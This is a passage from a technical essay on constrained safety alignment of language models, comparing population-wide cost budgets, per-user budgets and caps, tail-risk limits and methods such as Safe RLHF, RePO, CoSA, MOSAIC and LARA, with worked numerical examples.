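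The objective and the constraint also need the same weights. If the objective gives user u a weight vᵤ and the constraint uses a different weight wᵤ, the weights don't cancel, and the optimal policy for that user has an effective multiplier of λ·wᵤ/vᵤ. For example, if the objective averages reward over messages but the budget averages cost over users, someone who writes ten times as many messages as the average user has an effective multiplier of λ/10. A mismatch in how the code averages reward and cost could therefore introduce per-user multipliers by accident.

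### Safety compensation

Very safe responses can offset harmful ones across prompts as well as across users. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 meets a budget of 0, but the second response is still harmful.

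To keep safe responses from canceling out harmful ones in the average cost, Peng and colleagues require C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. Dai and colleagues started from the same rule but dropped it because it is hard to enforce. Peng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by averaging C⁺, which equals C when the cost is positive and 0 otherwise. Since C⁺ is never negative, its average is 0 only if the model never gives a harmful response.

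This changes the role of λ. No policy can bring the average of C⁺ strictly below 0, so the condition that guarantees a finite multiplier fails. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) uses a penalty that can only rise, up to a fixed maximum:

λₖ₊₁ = min(λₖ + α·E[C⁺], λ_max)

In each batch, a safe response is scored only by its reward R, so making it even safer doesn't improve its score. For a harmful response, the score is (R − λC) / (1 + λ), apart from scaling constants and the KL penalty.

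To show this compensation, the researchers trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, on which its starting average cost was above, near and below 0. On the last set, the model already met the budget, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. By the end of fine-tuning, Safe RLHF still produced unsafe responses in about a third of each batch of 128, while RePO produced only a few.

They also tested the finished models on new prompts. The cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF, which had also guided the training, scored one set, and GPT-4o judged another that was mostly different:

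| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
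| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

A model's average cost can be well below the budget even when many of its responses are unsafe. For the Safe RLHF version of Llama, the average was almost 7 below the budget, yet nearly a quarter of responses were unsafe.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of C⁺ alone, but on Llama the two methods also used different learning rates, and only RePO scaled down the reward. The researchers also kept λ at 1 or above for both methods on Llama. A true multiplier would have fallen towards zero once the constraint was slack, so Safe RLHF may have looked safer than an ordinary average constraint would.

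A population budget is also an average, so negative costs from one user offset positive costs from another, just as they do between prompts. The experiments do not show how large this effect would be between users, because they used a single reward model and did not account for who sent each prompt. When costs offset each other between prompts, one person may receive both the safe and the harmful responses, but between users, personal rewards steer the harmful responses to the same people every time.

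The remedy also applies here. If no response may have a positive cost, no user receives one, however highly their reward model scores it. But the rule depends heavily on the cost model being right about every response. Dai and colleagues' unified cost model gave about 14% of test responses a cost with the wrong sign, and a penalty that never falls would keep pushing the language model away from harmless answers that the cost model scored as harmful.

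### Limits on the worst responses

A developer can also limit the worst part of the cost distribution, which is less strict than a rule for every response. Dai and colleagues introduced their offset d to control the probability of harmful responses, but a limit on the average controls that probability only loosely. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety* for a quantity that is never negative. If its average is limited to μ, a share α of cases can still exceed a threshold t whenever α·t is less than μ. An average limit of 0.05 therefore allows almost half of cases to exceed 0.1. Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so even this bound on the share does not hold there.

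Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of bad cases. They fine-tune a model on a new task while allowing at most 5% of a set of safety examples to get worse by more than a threshold. In one test with harmful examples mixed into the training data, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful responses to 35.0% of hostile prompts before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 34.0% after fine-tuning with their method. On a larger Qwen model, two rival methods did about as well as theirs. Their main comparison doesn't include a version of the method that limits the average, so it doesn't show how much limiting the share of bad cases helps.

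Counting bad cases ignores how bad they are. The usual measure that accounts for severity is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines as the expected value over the worst ε share of outcomes. A CVaR constraint requires this value to stay below a budget. Suppose 95 responses in 100 have a cost of −10 and the other five have a cost of +5. The average cost is −9.25, but the average over the worst 5% is +5. Over the worst 10% it is −2.5, because that share includes safe responses whose negative costs again offset the positive ones, so the choice of ε matters a lot.

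*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying the same measure to reward, so that training maximizes the average reward over the worst share of responses. This guards against very low rewards but sets no limit on harm.

For Safe RLHF itself, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts each model's responses by cost and compares them rank by rank. The gaps at ranks where the new model has the lower cost must add up to a set amount. The ranks can be weighted to change what the constraint protects, so that counting only the highest-cost ranks corresponds to CVaR and equal weights correspond to the average. Because the sum leaves out ranks where the new model is worse, it guarantees the required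 reduction in risk only if no such ranks remain. The researchers say that these reverse gaps typically approach zero near the end of training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, three times each. By the cost model's own scores, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version and 96% for three others that emphasize high costs. The version with equal weights reached 92%, and one that uses a single rank reached 88%, with wide variation between runs. The claim that RAD is consistently safer is therefore too strong. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses, as a tail constraint should produce. It also won fewer comparisons on reward. On hostile prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's responses for harmlessness in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's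 in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) limit tail risk without retraining the model. They generate several responses to a prompt and keep those that an automatic scorer rates below a cutoff. They use human ratings to set the cutoff so that the worst human-rated outcomes stay within a limit with high confidence. If no response passes, the model declines to answer. The guarantee holds for prompts drawn from one population.

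None of these limits depends on which user received a response. In the population of nine users with a gap of 0 and one with a gap of 6, 10% of responses have a cost of +1 and 90% have a cost of −1. Ten users who each received harmful responses 10% of the time would produce the same pool of costs. The average, the share of harmful responses, the CVaR and the comparison by rank are therefore the same for both populations. To tell them apart, a developer would have to average each user's costs first and then look at the worst-off users. In the first population, the worst-off tenth is one person with an average cost of +0.72. A limit on that figure would lie between a population budget and a cap on every individual.

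### The case for a population budget

One argument for a population budget is that some harm falls on people outside the conversation. If a model helps write a phishing email, the victim's loss is the same whichever user asked for it. Such harm adds up across users, so it makes sense to limit the total. However, a fixed average allows twice as much harm when the number of responses doubles. A very safe answer to one person also does not repair the damage from another answer, so a budget on the average of C⁺, set somewhat above zero, would fit the argument better than a budget on the average of C.

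But harm to the user does not average out in this way. Dai and colleagues' categories of harm include self-harm, and if a response encourages someone to hurt themselves, safe answers to other people do not make up for it. For this kind of harm, the amount each person receives matters. Their cost model puts both kinds of harm on one scale, so a single population budget has to treat them alike. Huang and colleagues' result for several constraints suggests using a separate cost model and limit for each kind, but someone would first have to collect the labels.

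A population budget is also efficient because it allows harm where that adds the most reward. In the three-user example, it raises the total of reward minus KL penalty by 0.64 compared with individual budgets. But this total combines rewards with different units. If the users with gaps of 2 and 6 differ only in how consistently they answer, the more consistent one still gets about 39 times as many harmful responses.

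The cost side has a similar problem, because severity is not linear in cost. On the Bradley-Terry reading, a cost of +2 means an 88% chance that a response is harmful, and doubling the cost to +4 raises that chance only to 98%. In Peng and colleagues' example, the response with a cost of +5 is almost certainly harmful and the one with a cost of −10 almost certainly isn't, so about half the responses are harmful. Yet their average cost of −2.5 would correspond to a chance of about 8% for a single response. Averaging the probabilities instead of the costs would fix this, but it would still treat a crude insult and instructions for a weapon as equal if annotators were equally sure that both were harmful. Trading cost between users also treats the scores as amounts, whereas Chen and colleagues note that scores learned in RLHF capture the order of people's preferences but no absolute amounts.

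Probably the strongest argument for a single budget is a practical one, that an average over all users is easy to estimate. In the two-response example, with 10% of responses harmful, the standard error of the average cost is about 0.05 for a batch of 128 responses and 0.19 for ten responses to one user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic one. Such a guarantee is much easier to provide with data from the whole population. But the estimate applies only to the mix of users it was computed from. Chittepu and colleagues, in their work on choosing among a model's responses, warn that a multiplier may be wrong if the prompts used to set it differ from those in deployment. With personal rewards, a change in who uses the system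 can also make the multiplier wrong, even if the prompts stay the same.

A precise average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across users, and the harm is concentrated among those who ask for it. In the population of ten, one person receives 86% of the harmful responses. This may be a good outcome for crude jokes or violent fiction, because the people who want such material get it and nobody else has to. It is much harder to defend for dangerous instructions, since the people who want them most may be the most likely to use them, or for encouragement of self-harm, where a strong preference may itself be a sign of danger. The cost model would not account for any of this, because it scores only the prompt and the response, regardless of who is asking.

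## A cost budget for each user

A population budget limits only the average cost, so one user can receive most of the harm. An individual budget limits the expected cost of the responses that each user receives:

Eᵤ[C(y, x)] ≤ τᵤ, for every user u

The cost model C is still common to all users, and the limits τᵤ may be equal or different.

### One multiplier for each constraint

The Lagrangian method gives every constraint its own multiplier. If wᵤ·λᵤ stands for user u's multiplier, so that the weight wᵤ can move outside the brackets, training should:

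maximize Σᵤ wᵤ·(Eᵤ[Rᵤ − λᵤC] − β·KLᵤ + λᵤτᵤ)

No term contains more than one user's policy or multiplier, so the problem splits into a separate constrained problem for each user. The multiplier λᵤ is zero whenever user u's constraint is slack. Neither the weights nor the other users affect a user's solution, so adding harmless users no longer loosens the constraint on an eager one.

The split requires a model that can respond differently to each user. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study the case where everyone shares one model and the limits are on welfare instead of cost. They maximize a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor. At the optimum, person n's preferences count with weight wₙ + ηₙ, where wₙ is that person's weight in the sum and the multiplier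 ηₙ is positive only if their floor binds.

The researchers fitted preferences to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, then calculated the best model under several floors on each person's welfare. Without a floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. With one, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, because of a small number of people for whom it was binding. Protecting one person changes everyone's responses in a shared model, but only that person's responses under personal policies with individual budgets.

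The number of multipliers can become very large. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers systems that must be safe in every state they can reach. Such a system needs a separate multiplier for each state, so a neural network has to approximate the multipliers.

### Separate limits and equal limits

Each user can have a separate constraint while all users have the same cost budget. Separate constraints are easy to confuse with separate budgets because different multipliers look like different treatment. In the three-user example, holding everyone to the same limit requires three different multipliers, whereas a shared multiplier results in a different limit for each user. Wanting everyone to face the same safety standard is therefore a reason to use per-user multipliers rather than to object to them.

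A developer who gives each user a separate budget still has to choose the numbers. The budgets could be the same for everyone, stricter for people at greater risk, or set by some authorized party, and there is a reasonable case for each option.

### The same limit for everyone

If every user has the same budget, nobody gets more harmful responses just because they want them more. The developer doesn't have to judge how vulnerable or trustworthy each user is, or collect the health and employment details needed to do so. The limit is also easy to explain to users, unlike a multiplier.

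Equal budgets do not protect users equally when their prompts differ, because each budget limits only the average cost. Suppose 95 of a user's 100 prompts are questions about recipes, for which every response has a cost of −1, and the other five ask for something dangerous. Even if all five receive harmful responses with a cost of +1, the average cost is −0.9, so the constraint is slack and the multiplier is zero. Under the same budget, a user who sends only dangerous prompts gets harmful responses to at most 10% of them.

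Averaging C⁺, which counts negative costs as zero, would not solve this. The first user's average would be 0.05 and the second's 0.1, so the recipe questions would still dilute the harmful responses. A developer could average only over prompts for which the reference model sometimes gives harmful responses. This would make equal limits more meaningful but leave even fewer responses for checking whether any one user's limit holds.

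### Stricter limits for people at greater risk

The same response can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. A sympathetic reply, saying that it isn't selfish to want a pause, suits a 27-year-old joking about stress at work but could be fatal for a 19-year-old who is considering suicide. In the paper's illustration, the reply scores 5 out of 5 for safety in the first case and 1 in the second.

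The PENGUIN benchmark contains 14,000 scenarios in seven domains: life, education, relationships, health, social matters, finance and careers. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, including age, profession, emotional state and history of self-harm. Six language models answered the questions with and without the profiles, and their responses were rated from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation.

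The profiles raised the average rating from 2.8 to 4.0, an improvement of 43.2%. This is good evidence that models give more suitable answers when they know who is asking, but weaker evidence about harm in the narrow sense. Part of the gain follows from how the benchmark defines a good answer, since a model can hardly tailor its advice to a profile it hasn't seen. The profiles were also unusually complete. Only 0.4% of the Reddit profiles had all seven required attributes, and most people probably tell an assistant much less. Wu and colleagues also built a system that asks for missing information. It needed 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

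To fix the problem in this example, the cost model needs information about the danger of suicide. A stricter budget for the 19-year-old would not fix it, because a cost model whose only inputs are the question and the reply gives the sympathetic reply the same score for both people. Lowering τᵤ moves the language model towards responses that this cost model already scores as safer, and the sympathetic reply may well be one of them.

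A shared cost model can take the user's situation as part of its input, so the budget can stay the same for everyone. Annotators would have to judge each response alongside a user profile, which they did not do for Safe RLHF.

A stricter budget is appropriate when a person's vulnerability makes every harmful response worse by the same factor. If each harmful response does k times the usual damage to user u, a limit B on expected damage becomes k·Eᵤ[C⁺] ≤ B, or Eᵤ[C⁺] ≤ B/k. A user for whom harm is twice as bad therefore gets half the budget. Dividing by k doesn't work for an ordinary budget on C when that budget is negative, because half of −0.8 is −0.4, which is looser.

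*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recommend films and games without breaking a user's personal restrictions. For films, a language model reads the user's conversation and assigns one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. The system then looks up the film's severity scores, from 0 to 3, in five areas including violence and profanity. It weights these scores by their relevance to the user's sensitivity and divides by the maximum. A film counts as unsafe if the result is at least 0.66, or if the film contains a specific trigger the user wants to avoid, such as an animal's death.

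A film might have a severity of 3 for violence, 2 for frightening scenes and 1 for profanity. For a user whose sensitivity weights are 70% for violence and 30% for frightening scenes, its risk is (0.7·3 + 0.3·2)/3 = 0.9. This is above the threshold of 0.66, so the film is unsafe. For a user who only wants to avoid profanity, the risk is 0.33, so the film is safe. The threshold is the same for both users, but the film's cost differs. The weights here are illustrative, but the formula is from SafeCRS.

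SafeCRS also uses one penalty weight for all users, which Hao and colleagues set to 1.0. Its value hardly matters, because training subtracts the mean from the safety rewards and divides them by their standard deviation. Multiplying every penalty by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the result stays almost exactly the same. A second weight, which the method applies after this step when it adds the separate rewards together, does matter, and all users share that one too.

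In the film test, 35.1% of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations broke the user's restriction, compared with 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SafeCRS. The Llama model's top ten included 11.1% of the films that served as correct answers, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. But none of the other systems had a safety mechanism, so the comparison overstates how much this particular method adds. The Llama model's violation rate fell from 21.8% to 2.2% in the first stage of training, which taught it to filter out unsafe films. The second stage, which used the penalty, lowered the rate only from 2.2% to 1.2%.

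Human annotators reviewed 50 test cases. They agreed with the assigned sensitivity 93.3% of the time, but judged that the recommendations kept as correct answers respected the user's restriction only 74% of the time. In a separate check of 150 cases, they found violations in about 0.4% of the top ten recommendations from two of the trained models. The low violation rate seems real, though some of the data behind it are doubtful.

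An error rate of about 7% in assigning sensitivities is tolerable for films. It is more serious if the label is "suicidal" and leads a model to withhold information about medication. Stricter treatment also requires the system to infer things that people may not want to disclose. And vulnerable people often most need a frank answer. PENGUIN's results are consistent with this concern, since the models improved by using more knowledge of the person in their answers rather than by saying less.

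### Limits set by an authorized party

An organization sometimes has a good reason to change a safety rule for its members. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, give the example of a game developer that needs descriptions of bloody fights but does not want severed limbs. Their framework, CoSA, trains a model to follow a written safety configuration. An authorized person, such as a safety expert at the company, proposes the configuration, which the model provider reviews and can change. Other users can access only the adapted model and cannot edit the configuration.

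The researchers train the model on pairs of responses ranked by an error score. Each category of risk in a response adds 0.1 if the configuration allows it and 3 if it doesn't, and failing to address the request adds 1. A refusal therefore ranks above a response with forbidden content, but below a useful answer that contains only an allowed risk. Changing the configuration can switch a category's penalty between 3 and 0.1. In the terms of Safe RLHF, this changes the cost function, while the tradeoff between the penalties stays the same for everyone.

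Zhang and colleagues measure compliance by multiplying a response's helpfulness, between 0 and 1, by +1 if it follows the configuration and by −1 if it does not. Refusals count as zero. GPT-4o judged responses to 3,200 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model they trained averaged 0.408, compared with 0.217 for the original model given the configuration and five examples. For configurations with categories left out of training, the averages were 0.293 and 0.141.

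The trained model scored better mainly because it answered many more permitted requests. However, the share of its responses that were helpful but broke the configuration also rose, from 1.8% to 5.2% for familiar configurations and from 3.0% to 8.0% for new ones. An average score like this would not satisfy a provider who considers one forbidden response far worse than one unnecessary refusal. On a separate set of 200 prompts, written for five realistic organizations, one human annotator judged 77% of the trained model's responses helpful and safe and 8% helpful but unsafe.

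*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more rigid form of control. It leaves the language model unchanged and learns a few vectors for each safety rule. The system places these vectors in front of the user's message when the rule applies. A service could, for instance, switch on the rules for alcohol and betting for a minor and leave them off for an adult. *MOSAIC* tests five rules, covering addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, with requests that ordinary models do not refuse.

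GPT-5 judged whether the models refused when they should. With five vectors per rule and one active rule, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99.8% of forbidden requests and 4.3% of requests it should have answered. With four active rules, these figures were 100% and 1.8%. Written instructions worked much less well, succeeding 76.7% of the time with one rule and 44.5% with four. The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so the results do not show how well MOSAIC works on unfamiliar wording or against people who try to get around a rule.

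Peng, Chen and colleagues describe rules that depend on age, country or profession, but they do not say who may switch them on or how a service would verify these attributes. If users can simply state their own age, the rules offer little protection. CoSA's review process addresses this by keeping end users away from the configuration, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user might still override it with a cleverly written message. Review also gives the provider a lot of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their welfare floors likewise concentrate power in whoever sets them.

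Changing τᵤ instead of the rules is a poor way for an authorized party to grant an exemption, because training uses a looser budget wherever it adds the most reward. If a publisher gets a looser budget so that its writers can produce violent scenes, they may receive more hate speech or dangerous instructions instead, because all of these count towards the same expected cost. A rule can specify which content the exemption covers. Tightening a budget is less risky, since the worst result is usually a model that refuses too much.

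### Definitions of harm and amounts of harm

All four projects change what counts as harm or as an acceptable response, and none gives two users different allowances under the same definition.

| Project | What depends on the user | What stays the same | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENGUIN | How suitable a response is | The rating criteria | The user's profile |
| SafeCRS | Which films and games are unsafe | Risk threshold and penalty weight | A language model that infers sensitivities |
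| CoSA | Which content the model may produce | The charges for allowed and forbidden content | An authorized person, after the provider's review |
| MOSAIC | Which topics the model refuses | Refusal whenever an active rule applies | Not specified |

They therefore support a cost model that accounts for the user's situation, or explicit rules for particular groups, much more than they support unequal budgets. The clearest evidence on budgets alone comes from *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which reports results for different budgets with the same cost model. A looser budget made the trained model more helpful and less harmless, according to the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Changing the budget does seem to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but every user in that experiment had the same budget.

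No paper on arXiv appears to compare per-user multipliers with a shared multiplier in an experiment, though a company may have run such a test without publishing it. The comparison would need personal rewards and a common cost model. It would also need results for each user, because both methods could produce the same average cost.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study a similar population, in which people have different goals but agree about safety. Each person's total reward is a personal reward minus a shared penalty K for every unsafe action. Lin and Brown prove that if K is more than twice the largest possible personal reward over a whole sequence of actions, everyone prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. A large enough shared penalty can therefore enforce a ban for everyone, but a budget that permits some harm needs a penalty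 that matches each user's reward. Their experiments, mostly in simulated control tasks, do not compare shared and per-user multipliers.

### A population budget with a cap for each user

A developer doesn't have to choose between limiting total harm and limiting each person's share. Training can keep the population budget τ and add a looser cap κ on every user's expected cost:

Σᵤ wᵤ·Eᵤ[C] ≤ τ, and Eᵤ[C] ≤ κ for every user u

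Let λ be the multiplier for the population budget and wᵤ·μ(u) the multiplier for user u's cap. Subtracting both penalties from the objective gives:

Σᵤ wᵤ·(Eᵤ[Rᵤ] − β·KLᵤ) − λ·(Σᵤ wᵤ·Eᵤ[C] − τ) − Σᵤ wᵤ·μ(u)·(Eᵤ[C] − κ)

Collecting the terms that contain user u's policy leaves:

wᵤ·(Eᵤ[Rᵤ − (λ + μ(u))·C] − β·KLᵤ)

Each user's penalty on cost is therefore λ + μ(u). The λ term applies to every user, and μ(u) is zero for users below their cap. The sum has the same form as the weight wₙ + ηₙ that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive, but ηₙ increases the weight on a person's own preferences, while μ(u) reduces it.

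In the three-user example, suppose that on average 10% of responses may be harmful (τ = −0.8), and no user may exceed 20% (κ = −0.6). The user with a gap of 6 would otherwise exceed the cap, so their harmful rate is 20% and their total penalty is (6 + ln 4)/2 = 3.69. The other two rates must then add up to 10%, which happens when λ is about 2.17. The remaining 1.52 of the capped user's penalty is μ(u).

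| Reward gap (g) | λ | μ(u) | Total penalty | Harmful responses with the cap | Harmful responses without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 2.17 | 1.52 | 3.69 | 20% | 29% |

The cap moves harm to the other users without reducing the total, so a developer who wants to lower total harm has to lower τ as well. The shared multiplier falls from 3.44 to 2.17 because the eager user no longer takes up so much of the budget. The other two users benefit by their own measure, since their policies can stay closer to the reference model. Compared with individual budgets of −0.8, the scheme raises the total of reward minus KL penalty by 0.46, almost three quarters of the 0.64 gain from the population budget alone. This total adds rewards in different units, however, so it may not mean much.

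The cap matters more in a larger population. With nine users who have a gap of 0 and one with a gap of 6, a population budget allows the eager user a harmful rate of 86%. A cap lowers this to 20%, while the other users' rates rise from 1.5% to 8.9%. If more harmless users join and λ falls, μ(u) rises by the same amount, so the eager user's total penalty stays at 3.69 and their harmful rate stays at 20%.

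If κ equals τ, all three users reach their caps together, and the population budget adds no further constraint. Any λ between 0 and 1.10 then gives the same policies, as long as each μ(u) makes up the difference. Training could settle on any of these combinations, so an engineer who looked only at λ might misjudge how strict the system was.

The scheme is a derivation, and it depends on training that finds μ(u) and keeps it from drifting back down. But it combines the better parts of both budgets. The average budget covers harm to the public, the per-user caps limit what any one person receives, and most users need no personal multiplier.

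### Cases that strain the scheme

A novelist and a would-be attacker may both ask how a character could poison a reservoir. If they send the same prompts and have the same reward gap, they have the same multiplier and get the same responses. No choice of budget can separate them, because neither the reward model nor the cost model represents their intentions. A reviewed exemption for the novelist's publisher could help if it covered fictional violence but excluded working instructions. A user's claim to be a novelist is much weaker evidence, because the attacker can make it too. Instructions that could kill many people should be banned. Even a 20% cap on them is far too lenient, since the attacker may need only one good answer.

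The model may have to move far from the reference model to meet some users' constraints. Someone who advises drug users on safer doses might send only prompts for which the cost model scores 99.9% of the reference model's responses as harmful. In the two-response example, if this adviser has a reward gap of 0, bringing the harmful rate down to 10% takes a multiplier of 4.55, higher than the 4.10 for the eager user with a gap of 6. The KL penalty is 5.9, compared with 0.37 when half of the reference model's responses are harmful. A high multiplier is therefore not a sign of bad intentions. Here it may mean that the cost model wrongly treats useful advice as harmful, and the remedy is to correct the cost model or review an exemption.

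If no available response is safe enough for a user, no finite multiplier can enforce that user's budget. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, gives each state a multiplier that is zero when its constraint is slack, finite at the boundary and infinite when the constraint cannot be met. In practice, the method treats a multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite. A language model could similarly switch to a refusal or a referral to a person when a user's multiplier passes the threshold. Without such a fallback, a population budget would require safer responses to other users to offset the costs that training could not reduce.

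A person with several accounts has a separate cap on each. A 20% cap limits the rate of harmful responses, so splitting the same messages among five accounts doesn't directly allow more of them. But if the population budget counts users equally, extra harmless accounts can lower λ and so allow more harmful responses on another account, until that account's rate reaches the cap. This is realistic only in a small population, such as a single company's deployment, because nine extra accounts among a million would barely change the average.

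A cap on the rate of harmful responses lets their number grow with use. At the 20% cap, someone who sends 100 messages a month can get 20 harmful responses, and someone who sends 1,000 can get 200. For harm to other people, the number matters more than the rate. A developer could instead allow each user K harmful responses a month, which caps the rate at K/n for a user who sends n messages. If K is 20, the cap for the person who sends 1,000 messages is 2%. With a reward gap of 6, meeting that cap takes a total penalty of 4.95, compared with 3.69 for the 20% cap.

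Users can get around a limit on the rate by adding harmless messages, and a limit on the number by opening more accounts, each with a new allowance. Neither method works against the other limit. To guard against determined users, a service would need both limits and a way to recognize when several accounts belong to the same person.

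## Computing a multiplier for each user

To enforce individual budgets, a service has to find the multiplier that fits each user's reward, possibly for millions of users. It can do this before the language model is trained, during training, or when the finished model is answering requests. The published experiments on these methods all use a single reward model, so the per-user versions below are derivations that nobody appears to have tested.

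### Alternating updates for every user

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. Repeating this for each user requires only two extra numbers per user to track the constraint, a multiplier and a moving average of recent costs. Training and storing a separate language model takes far more resources. Dai and colleagues trained with a language model, a frozen reference model, a reward model and a cost model, all with 7 billion parameters. Users can share the reference and cost models, and a personal reward model is small if users share most of its parameters. But a separate language model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 14 petabytes for a million users. Low-rank adapters would reduce the storage, though each user would still need a training run.

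Each run takes many steps because λ can move only after the language model has adjusted to its previous value. The user with a reward gap of 6 needs a multiplier of 4.10. Starting from 1, with Dai and colleagues' later learning rate of 0.04, λ takes 19 updates to pass 4, even if the policy reaches its optimum after every update and the cost estimate is exact.

Users could instead share one training run. With 1,000 users and batches of 128 responses, the average user would contribute one response about every eight steps, and a moving average of that user's costs would mostly reflect older versions of the model.

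Huang and colleagues also warn that alternating updates may never converge, even when the underlying problem is convex. In the standard example, one player chooses x to minimize the product xy while another chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size η, their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at each step, so they spiral outwards. In RLHF, the KL penalty damps these oscillations, and Safe RLHF worked with a single multiplier. An engineer can watch one multiplier's curve and adjust the learning rate when it oscillates, but can hardly do this for a million curves.

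### Solving for the multiplier before training

The dual function from the derivation of λ contains only averages over the reference model's responses. A computer can therefore minimize it before any training begins. Huang and colleagues do this in a method called MoCAN:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them with the reward and safety models.
2. Use the stored scores to find the λ that minimizes the dual function.
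3. Train the language model once, on R − λC.

Their constraint requires the model's average safety to exceed the reference model's by a margin b, which is the same as setting τ to the reference model's average cost minus b. For training, they take pairs of responses and draw each winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for the difference in R − λC. They then fit the model to these comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning.

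Huang and colleagues tried eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The stored scores predicted the trained models' safety improvements well, and the models nearly met their constraints. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, later tested this one-shot method with the same starting model and cost model at margins from 3 to 9, but found that it tended to fall short of small margins and overshoot large ones. The calculation seems to give roughly the right multiplier, but the trained network does not quite match the policy the formula assumes.

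Huang and colleagues suggest reusing the stored scores for other margins and other values of β. The scores can also be reused for other rewards, because replacing R with Rᵤ doesn't change the responses or their costs.

The analysis of inaccurate models in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* is also encouraging for personal rewards. Errors in the reward model lower the objective that the policy achieves, while constraint violations depend on errors in the safety model. This is because the multiplier is fitted to the same reward that the policy follows, even if that reward describes the user badly. A poor personal reward model therefore makes responses less helpful without necessarily making them less safe. The result assumes that the ideal policy also meets the constraint under the estimated models, which the paper describes as hard to verify.

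This protection holds only while the multiplier and the policy use the same reward. If new comparisons raise a user's fitted reward gap from 2 to 6 and the service keeps the old multiplier of 2.10, the ideal share of harmful responses rises from 10% to 86%. The service should recompute the multiplier whenever it refits a reward model.

### Choosing among responses with LARA

Solving for λ in advance still leaves one training run per user. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids training the language model at all. It uses the multiplier to choose among responses from a frozen model:

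1. For each of N calibration prompts, sample K responses from the reference model and score their reward r and cost c.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β). Compute the weighted average cost for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
3. If this cost is within the budget at λ = 0, stop there. Otherwise, run a binary search between 0 and an upper limit Λ. When the cost is above the budget, keep the upper half of the interval, and when it is below, keep the lower half.
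4. Give the score r − λc to whatever method selects the model's output.

The binary search works because expected cost never rises with λ. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of length 20 to about 0.00002.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods use a score to adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. Chittepu and colleagues describe their multiplier as only a heuristic for these methods, because the exact adjustment would require a sum over every possible continuation.

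They calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,024 prompts and Qwen2.5-3B on 256, all from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. Llama had a budget of −4 and a multiplier of 0.6, and Qwen had a budget of 0.8 and a multiplier of 2.0. They chose a looser budget for Qwen because its responses had higher costs to begin with. They report training the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which does not fix a zero point, so neither budget corresponds to a known level of harm.

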